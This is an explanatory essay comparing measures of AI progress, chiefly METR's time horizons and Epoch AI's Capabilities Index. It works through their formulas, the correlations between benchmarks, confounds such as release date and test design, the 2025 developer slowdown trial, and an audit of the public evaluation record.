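# Do measures of AI progress agree? Capability trends compared with one another and with evidence from real work

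## The measures being compared and what agreement between them means

Researchers track AI progress with several kinds of measure. The most familiar is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer show further improvement. Most benchmarks reach that point within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore built ceiling-free measures, which have no maximum score and can in principle keep rising as models improve. They also use field evidence from trials with workers, output records, and data on revenue, usage and adoption. These measures may not all track the same progress or give the same estimate of its speed.

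Two 2025 studies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, show the difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of software task a model can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Yet *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in a randomized trial run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Both studies looked at much the same generation of models.

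### Four kinds of number and their units

Before comparing such numbers, it helps to know what kind of scale each one uses. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains the kinds of scale using temperature. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as which of two things is hotter. An interval scale has equal steps, so warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase as warming from 20 °C to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes multiplication meaningful, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The claim that AI progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of steps.

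A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and estimates the rest, runs the model several times on each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

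Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. For example, a model might have a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with base-2 logarithms so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. It should succeed σ(1.2) = 77% of the time on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings below the horizon, and 23% of the time on a four-hour task. The same curve crosses 80% at about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

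Time horizons are measured in minutes of human labour. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI can work unsupervised, and the AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

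The measured length of a task also depends a good deal on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain the code. Horizons also vary by subject. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software. Although the formula is "ceiling-free", the supply of hard tasks is limited, and since May 2026 METR has marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set.

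A composite index gives each model one score, estimated jointly from many tests of differing difficulty. The leading example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes. Its method, which Ho and colleagues set out, resembles an item response model, the statistical tool with which psychologists estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items from the same results. Whole benchmarks take the place of single questions:

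score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model with C = 1.5 should score σ(1) = 73% on a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 2, and 27% on a harder benchmark with D = 2 and the same steepness. In practice only the scores are known, so researchers estimate the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same benchmarks, provided that scores from enough other models link those benchmarks together.

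This formula doesn't fix a zero point or a unit. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves all the differences the same. If every C and D is doubled and every α is halved, the model above has C = 3, D = 2 and α = 1, and still scores 73%. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale. They gave WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

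Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless and defends only comparisons between models. It says a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis doubts this because it depends on assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve of the same basic shape. If the shapes differ between benchmarks, the scores still rank the models but don't reliably show how far apart they are.

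Contests between models yield a pairwise rating, a score inferred from which of two models wins, or which of two answers a person prefers. The best-known system is Elo, from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.78, whoever the opponent is. A gap in ratings therefore has a definite meaning, unlike a gap in most AI scores, but it measures only the chance of winning. Lewis gives the example of a model that beats another at coding problems 99.9% of the time. Its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding, because a slight edge that shows up in every contest is enough to produce an enormous lead.

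A randomized trial measures uplift, the change in a worker's speed or output caused by access to AI. Chance decides for each task whether the worker may use AI, so that the two groups of tasks should differ in nothing else on average. Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

S is the percentage change in the time tasks take, so if they average 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, S is +19%. A worker would then complete about 16% fewer tasks an hour, while an S of −50% would mean working twice as fast. Minutes have a true zero, so the scale is not in dispute. S describes particular workers, tasks, tools and months rather than the model itself. Workers who are allowed to use AI can also choose not to, so a trial partly measures how well they judge when it will help.

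A single trial also measures the effect of AI at only one date. The 19% slowdown is such a measurement, whereas the doubling time of seven months is a rate of change. The two findings of 2025 are logically compatible, because models can improve quickly and still not be good enough to speed up a particular kind of work. It is still surprising that models that had improved so quickly did not help these developers at all.

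### What it takes for two measures to agree

Psychologists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, and they distinguish several kinds of evidence that a measure can be trusted. One is convergent validity, a measure's agreement with different measures of the same thing. For example, if a mercury thermometer and an electronic one give the same readings all year, the most likely explanation is that both respond to temperature, because they work on different physical principles.

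Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not move with things it is not supposed to measure. Early air thermometers with open tubes failed this test because their liquid moved with air pressure as well as with heat. A coding benchmark would fail in the same way if it ranked models by how much of its answer key had leaked into their training data. Criterion validity is a measure's ability to predict an outcome people care about, such as whether pipes will freeze tonight in the case of a thermometer. Agreement between time horizons and the ECI is convergent evidence, while developer trials and revenue bear on criterion validity.

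Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when the measures are more independent. Two thermometers with the same misprinted scale can agree and both be wrong. The ceiling-free measures are at least similar in form, because each passes the difference between two quantities through a logistic curve. In Epoch AI's index, these are the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D. The corresponding terms in METR's formula are log h, where h is the model's time horizon, and log t, where t is the time a human needs for the task. METR therefore bases difficulty on human working time, whereas Epoch AI infers it from models' scores. In a pairwise rating, the opponent's rating takes the place of the test's difficulty.

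This relationship also explains why the published charts look so different. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in minutes of time horizon can show the same progress, because adding a fixed amount to a quantity's logarithm multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Measures can agree to different degrees, as the invented figures below illustrate. Three hypothetical indices score three models released a year apart. Suppose the conversion, already set using older models, is five index points per doubling of the horizon.

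| Model | Released | Time horizon | Index P | Index Q | Index R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | January 2024 | 10 minutes | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Y | January 2025 | 40 minutes | 130 | 125 | 122 |
| Z | January 2026 | 160 minutes | 140 | 130 | 140 |

All the columns rank the models in the same order: Z is better than Y, and Y is better than X. To agree in growth rates as well, two measures must show the same speed of progress and the same changes of speed, once a conversion between their units is fixed. The horizon doubles twice a year, and Index P rises by ten points a year, which is also two doublings if five points count as one doubling, so those two agree in everything. Index Q agrees with the horizon in levels, meaning that it orders and spaces the same models alike, with Y halfway between X and Z. But it gains only five points a year, which is half the horizon's speed at the same conversion.

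Index R agrees with the horizon only on order. It gains 2 points in the first year and 18 in the second, nine times as many, while the horizon doubles steadily. A thermometer whose tube narrows towards the top would behave the same way, ranking every day correctly but making steady warming look as if it were accelerating. R and P still have a correlation of 0.91, so a high correlation between two measures is weak evidence that they agree about pace.

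The disagreement about speed also depends on fixing the conversion beforehand. Otherwise, one could fit it to these three models, at two and a half points of Index Q per doubling, and the disagreement would vanish. Ho and colleagues fitted a real conversion of this kind, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability. They used about 60% of the models for which they had METR's figures and kept the rest to check it. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When a conversion fits past models this well, the two measures agree on average speed over that period more or less by construction. The informative test is whether the conversion still holds for later models, and whether both measures speed up at the same time.

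Two versions of the same measure can agree on the levels of individual models but differ on the growth rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The new time horizons for individual models generally fell inside the old error bars, so by that standard the two versions agreed. But the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

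An error that changes every model's horizon by the same proportion does not affect the measured pace of progress. If all the horizons were halved, the doubling time would stay the same, which is one reason Kwa and colleagues trusted their slope more than any single horizon. Errors that grow towards the frontier are a greater problem for claims about pace. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake of this kind had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

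### Four positions

There are four competing explanations of how the measures fit together. The first is that they all record a single shared advance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* supports this by finding that one dimension of general capability dominates benchmark results. The second, from Lewis and other critics of that inference, is that agreement among tests proves less than it seems to, because tests designed around the same models can share the same distortions. The third, from those who give more weight to field evidence, is that AI achieves less in real work than its scores suggest. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility about their own result. The fourth is that tests and field results can both be right because they reward different things. Becker (2025) pursued this explanation for the two METR findings in *Why Agent Hype can fall short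 of reality*.

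## The case that capability measures record one shared advance

Models that do well on maths benchmarks tend to do well on coding and reasoning benchmarks too, which Epoch AI reads as evidence of "a common factor driving AI capabilities". Different groups wrote these tests, with different questions and marking methods. If AI companies improved maths, coding and reasoning as separate skills, one at a time, there would be no particular reason for the same models to lead in all three.

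### How closely separate tests rank the same models

Epoch AI measured the pattern with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests place the same models. For each model, take the difference d between its rank on one test and its rank on the other. With n models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models take two tests, and the top model on one comes third on the other while the rest keep their order. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Epoch AI used ranks because benchmark scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, so scores on two tests of very different difficulty may not rise in proportion to each other even when both tests put the models in the same order.

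Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method) in pairs with at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The typical pair of tests therefore disagrees about as much as the two in the example. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

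The argument rests mainly on the small gap between those last two figures. Even two maths tests don't rank models identically, because each has its own questions and its own noise, so 0.79 is a rough guide to how much agreement to expect from tests of the same subject. A maths test and a coding test agree nearly as much. If the subjects were separate abilities, the second figure should be far lower. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 62% within a subject and 46% across subjects. The gap looks larger on this measure, but roughly three-quarters of the predictable variation is still common to all subjects.

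Individual correlations in the study are unreliable. With only five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The median of more than a hundred pairs is more reliable, though the pairs reuse many of the same models. Epoch AI also warns that tests covering a long span of release dates will correlate highly almost regardless of what they measure. Its METR data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two in the same order.

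Rank correlations also compare only the order of models. Showing a shared advance requires measuring how far apart the models are, and Epoch AI relies on its index for that.

### How the ECI joins tests that share few models

A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common, because the old model fails the new tests and the new model gets nearly everything right on the old ones. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test.

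The solution is to use models that took both an easier test and a harder one. Suppose every test has a steepness of 1 in the ECI formula. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A later model scores 88% on the same test, which puts it two units above the old model. It scores 27% on a harder test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the harder test is three units more difficult than the easy one. A newer model has taken only the harder test and scores 73%. That puts it one unit above the harder test's difficulty and therefore four units above the old model, even though the two models never took the same test.

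With real data the links disagree slightly, and the steepness of each test is also unknown. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted all the values together, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results because these make weak links. For the public index, Epoch AI also corrects the scores for guessing before fitting. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for example, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

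One advance can look gradual on one test and sudden on another because tests differ in steepness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The two have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but ARC-AGI is more than twice as steep. On Epoch AI's account, the same ten-point gain, from 140 to 150, should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

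The fit could have described the data poorly, because it uses only roughly 255 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark, to reproduce 1,324 scores. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit used no release dates or information about computing power, yet its estimates of the best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line over time.

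The prediction errors also have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things. Such differences are compatible with Epoch AI's position as long as they remain small compared with the shared rise in capability. Testing whether one number is enough to describe that capability requires factor analysis.

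### What the Bayesian revision changed

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry presented a new statistical basis for the index on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*. The new method keeps the formula linking capability, difficulty and steepness, but it produces a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark, whereas Ho and colleagues looked for the single best set of values. Epoch AI now reports the average of each model's range with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

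Ho and colleagues set the length of each original error bar by moving one model's capability up or down until the total error of the fit grew by 5%. The bars show how sensitive the fit is to a model's capability, but they don't give the probability of any particular value.

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so erratic benchmarks influence the result less than consistent ones. It allows for less noise near the ends of the scale. If a model expected to score 50% on a benchmark typically lands within 10 percentage points of that figure, a model expected to score 95% typically lands within about 4. Epoch AI has accordingly tightened the entry rule from four benchmark scores of any size to four between 10% and 90%, because a score close to either end gives little information about a model's capability.

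The Bayesian method makes comparisons between models more direct. Before the revision, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, and the overlap alone doesn't show how likely it is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better model. The Bayesian method generates thousands of complete sets of plausible values, and the share of sets in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than o1 is an estimate of that probability.

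The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they anchor the scale, and the intervals for all other models describe their position relative to those two. The intervals are right only if a single number can adequately describe each model. The revision gives better estimates of uncertainty under that assumption but doesn't test it.

### Whether the time horizon is independent of the index

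The time horizon looks like an ideal outside check on the ECI. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff explained that a model raises its ECI by making progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models, and its time horizon by succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks. They added that the index did not use METR's benchmarks, but might in the future.

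Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR Time Horizons among the ECI's 59 inputs, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* confirms that the figures come straight from METR's own analysis. So a correlation between today's ECI and the time horizon is partly a correlation of the horizon with itself. A model needs only four usable scores to enter the index, so METR's result could be a quarter of the evidence for some models. The same problem affects the median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks in Epoch AI's correlation study. Epoch AI says this is to be expected, since the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

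The dependence is one-way, because METR doesn't use the ECI, but the two projects' staff overlap. In AB Statistical Consulting's *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Barry describes working on the statistical model behind METR's horizons before he joined Epoch AI in May 2026 to manage the ECI. This overlap makes it more likely that the projects share habits of analysis, but it doesn't affect either set of data.

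The best evidence of agreement therefore comes from 2025, when the index did not yet include the horizon, and from predictions for models that METR had not yet measured.

### Predicting time horizons from the index

Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from capability to time horizon with an R², the share of variation accounted for, of 0.85. They also fitted conversions from single benchmarks. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common with METR was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath's was 0.97, but it had only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time.

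This is probably the most persuasive result for Epoch AI's position. The combined score predicted METR's results better than the typical single test did, even though METR's tasks are mostly software work and much of the index has nothing to do with software. This is what we should expect if each test is a noisy measure of the same underlying quantity, because pooling the tests cancels out some of the noise.

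The fitted conversion is also close to Epoch AI's launch figure of about five ECI points per doubling. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the public index, so 0.19 units is about 4.5 points. The formula predicts a horizon of three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

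A later fit allows a harder test, because Epoch AI used it in December 2025 to predict the horizons of three new models from their ECI scores. Mordi, writing on the news site Aigazine, reported an R² of 0.92 and predictions of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This second-hand account treats the predictions almost as if they were results.

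For two of the models, METR measured time horizons about 1.9 times as long as predicted. It estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 in February 2026, as recorded by akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. METR's correction of March 2026 narrows the gap for GPT-5.2 somewhat. If the correction reduced that estimate by the full 20%, the horizon would be 5.3 hours, still about 1.5 times as long as predicted.

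An R² of 0.92 is compatible with errors of this size because horizons differ enormously between old and new models. Suppose their standard deviation is two doublings, or a factor of four. An R² of 0.92 then leaves a typical error of a little over half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.5, so a miss by a factor of 1.9 would not be unusual.

METR's measurements are also too imprecise to refute the predictions. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the predicted 2.6 hours. At five points per doubling, that interval is as wide as 17 ECI points, nearly the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The ECI scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At the same conversion rate, that uncertainty alone turns the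 predicted 4.9 hours into a range from about 3.5 to 9 hours. Predictions this loose are hard to refute, so their agreement with METR's measurements only modestly supports the theory behind them.

The prediction errors weaken the claim of agreement more over short periods than over long ones. A factor of 1.9 is about nine-tenths of a doubling, or four months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Horizons have doubled many times over several years, so an error of four months hardly matters on that scale, and the two measures plainly rise together. Epoch AI also reports that both sped up during 2024. But rival models often come out within weeks of each other, and their horizons can differ by as much as the prediction error or more. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both appeared on 5 February 2026, and METR's figures for them that month were 6.5 and 14.5 hours. The ECI can't reliably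 predict differences of that kind. Both December predictions were also too low. With only two models, this may be chance, or it may be an early sign that the conversion rate was drifting.

Some later predictions exceed what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. In AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry read the values off a published chart and found that they tracked the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon with an R² above 0.99. That fit covers only models METR had already measured, so it is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. Barry forecast 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable readings, and the second is also longer than METR's longest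 task, which takes a person 30 hours. He also predicted 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours for the same two models, and METR has enough tasks of that length to test those predictions.

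## The case that agreement among tests proves less than it seems

Two tests can rank models alike without either confirming the other. Suppose that a model's score on any test is the sum of its capability, a distortion common to all tests, and noise peculiar to that test. If these parts vary independently, the correlation between two such tests is

r = (V_C + V_S) / (V_C + V_S + V_E)

where V_C, V_S and V_E are the variances of the capability, the shared distortion and the noise. With variances of 8, 0 and 2, r is 0.8. With variances of 4, 4 and 2, r is still 0.8, although half of what the tests have in common now has nothing to do with capability. Pooling many tests, as the ECI does, reduces the noise but leaves the shared distortion untouched. Epoch AI's correlations therefore can't show by themselves how much of the agreement comes from capability. Lewis and other critics suspect that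 release dates, test content and test design account for a good part of it.

### Models of different ages

Among children aged 2 to 12, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age. Height is a poor predictor of vocabulary if we look only at seven-year-olds. The growth in both is real, but the correlation across ages doesn't show that a single ability causes both.

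Comparisons also mix older and newer AI models. In the invented figures below, three new models appear each year and take a maths test and a coding test.

| Year | Maths scores | Coding scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A 10%, B 15%, C 20% | A 20%, B 15%, C 10% |
| 2024 | D 40%, E 45%, F 50% | D 50%, E 45%, F 40% |
| 2025 | G 70%, H 75%, I 80% | G 80%, H 75%, I 70% |

Within each year the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, so ρ is −1. Over all nine models, the squared rank differences add up to 24 and ρ is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8, which is higher than the median Epoch AI found for real benchmarks. Two more years of the same pattern would raise ρ to 0.93, but someone choosing among the 2025 models would still find that the two tests rank them in opposite orders.

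Release date also strongly predicts real scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that its own capability scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models and 0.88 with release date across 757 models. If the ECI follows release date equally closely, two scales with nothing else in common should correlate at about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. On the same assumption, the correlation between the paper's scale and the ECI would be about 0.69 with date held constant. This estimate is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that release dates explain much, though not all, of the 0.93 correlation.

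*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a more direct check by comparing only models of similar date, using four older benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding. The mean correlation between the benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from April to September 2024, and 0.43 among four released after that. The first figure counts against the critics, because it shows strong agreement among models released within about a year of each other. The last appears to support them, but it is based on only four models.

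Correlations also tend to fall among models of the same age because these models differ less in capability, so noise makes up more of the differences between their scores. In the formula above, with no shared distortion, cutting the variance of capability from 8 to 2 lowers r from 0.8 to 0.5. A low correlation among similar models is therefore weak evidence that the tests measure different things.

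Researchers can instead keep all the models and remove the time trend. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then correlating the remaining variation between benchmarks. All ten pairs were still positively correlated, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but he also gives 0.82 as the mean for a different set of eight benchmarks. His other results for the five benchmarks imply a mean of about 0.87 before the adjustment, so the correlation probably fell by more than he states.

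Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment to the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard (one model can appear under several reasoning settings). The largest of three underlying dimensions accounted for 74.5% of the variation common to the tests before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

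Model size, like age, makes tests agree more, because larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant dimension in a large set of open-model leaderboard results was mostly a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the mean correlation between the tasks Kearns studied from 0.64 to 0.48.

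All these adjustments weaken the agreement among tests, but much of it remains. They cannot show whether the upward trend is real progress, because they remove that trend. As Zhu points out, newer models come with better data, algorithms and training, so some of the rise in scores over time is real improvement. The adjusted correlations show only whether tests agree about which models are ahead or behind for their age.

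### Content and format in common

Most of METR's tasks are software work, and maths and coding are two of the four categories into which Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks. Test makers like such tasks partly because a program can mark them, by comparing a number with the right answer or by running the code. AI companies like them for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program that can mark a test can also identify which attempts to reward.

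If a company gets better at this kind of training, its models' scores should rise on most of these tests together. The models might improve much less at work that takes an expert to judge, such as advising a client or planning a research project. The time horizon and the ECI would then agree, but both would overstate general progress.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them capability tests, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. Capability tests with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as tests with the same label did. Epoch AI found nearly the same pattern and took it as a sign of a common factor. Desai and colleagues conclude that the labels may not correspond to distinguishable abilities. Both interpretations can be true, but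 if Desai and colleagues are right, agreement between a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test is hardly agreement between different measures.

Desai and colleagues' findings about format are harder to explain by a shared capability alone. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same type of task or scoring method, correlated more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject. The accuracy version of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. The study included only benchmarks that a computer can score, so its data can't show whether rankings would change if people did the scoring.

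Tests can also agree because their questions have leaked into training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. If newer models have seen more of the older tests, leaks will raise their scores on many of those tests at once, which will look like broad progress.

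Some evidence counts against this case. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Agreement evidently extends beyond exam-style maths and coding problems. But these correlations include the effect of release dates, and one of the four, Terminal-Bench, consists of tasks at a computer's command line.

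### Tests built around current models

Lewis argues that test makers, intentionally or not, tune their benchmarks to distinguish among current models and those expected soon. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) openly recommends such tuning. It says the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and calls a benchmark dead if the top model starts at 80%. Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, suggests questions so hard that models three times better than current ones would still score zero.

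Some methods choose questions based on how current models answer them. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes new versions of existing questions, tries them on several models, and keeps those that expose shared weaknesses. Developers also change which tests they report. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that once a family of models scored highly on a benchmark, developers tended to use it less or not at all for later models in the family.

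These habits can make unrelated tests show similar progress curves. Suppose two teams publish benchmarks in the same spring, one in chemistry and one in law, and both choose questions that the best current models nearly always fail. Scores on both will climb from near 0% to near 100% over roughly the same years, largely because both teams chose questions that the same models failed. Test design doesn't explain why the scores rise, though, because that still requires the models to improve.

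The selection of questions can also make a new test rank models more like the old tests do. If its makers discard a question as faulty whenever a weaker model answers it correctly and a stronger one doesn't, they are using the old ranking to build the new test. Part of the agreement between the new test and the old ones then comes from how the makers chose the questions.

A larger problem for a composite index is that the tests and the models change together. If the index rises sharply between two generations, the models may have improved a great deal, or the newer tests may be more sensitive to small improvements. The ECI's steepness estimates can separate these possibilities only if all benchmarks share one basic curve, which Lewis doubts. He suspects that a change in the mix of tests contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

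The time horizon is less exposed to this problem because it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. But METR still chooses the tasks, and it has had to revise the collection as models improved.

### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) planned to forecast capability milestones from the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. He concluded that the public data couldn't support the forecast and audited the data instead. His paper, a preprint, covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems. Costa selected these systems for their historical importance or because the forecast needed them, so his percentages describe only those systems.

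Training compute would be a useful outside check on the time horizon, since nobody infers it from test scores. Costa found compute estimates for 43 of the 62 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate. These included every closed release from 2026 in the sample, so the check is weakest for the newest and most capable models.

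Costa also found that of the 71 quantitative events in the record, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 depend on the same tasks and methods, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Costa says this is not a criticism of METR, whose thorough documentation made the audit possible.

The 73.2% probably overstates METR's dominance. Costa chose systems partly for an analysis that needed time horizons. He also records both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which would account for exactly 52 events. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 events, or 58%.

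His most informative result for the pace of progress concerns METR's change of task collection in January 2026. Seven systems had horizons under both the old and the new version. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope b were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a b of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models with old horizons of 10 and 160 minutes, four doublings apart, would be about 4.8 doublings apart on the new version, a ratio of 28 instead of 16. The same models, with the same release dates, would appear to have improved about a fifth faster. This would by itself shorten METR's old doubling time from 165 days to 137, which is most of the drop to the 131 days METR reported.

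The slope doesn't show which version is closer to the truth, and the newer one may well be better. The slope is also imprecise. Leaving out one system at a time gave values from 1.126 to 1.275, and the method treats the old horizons as exact even though METR's error bars on them are wide.

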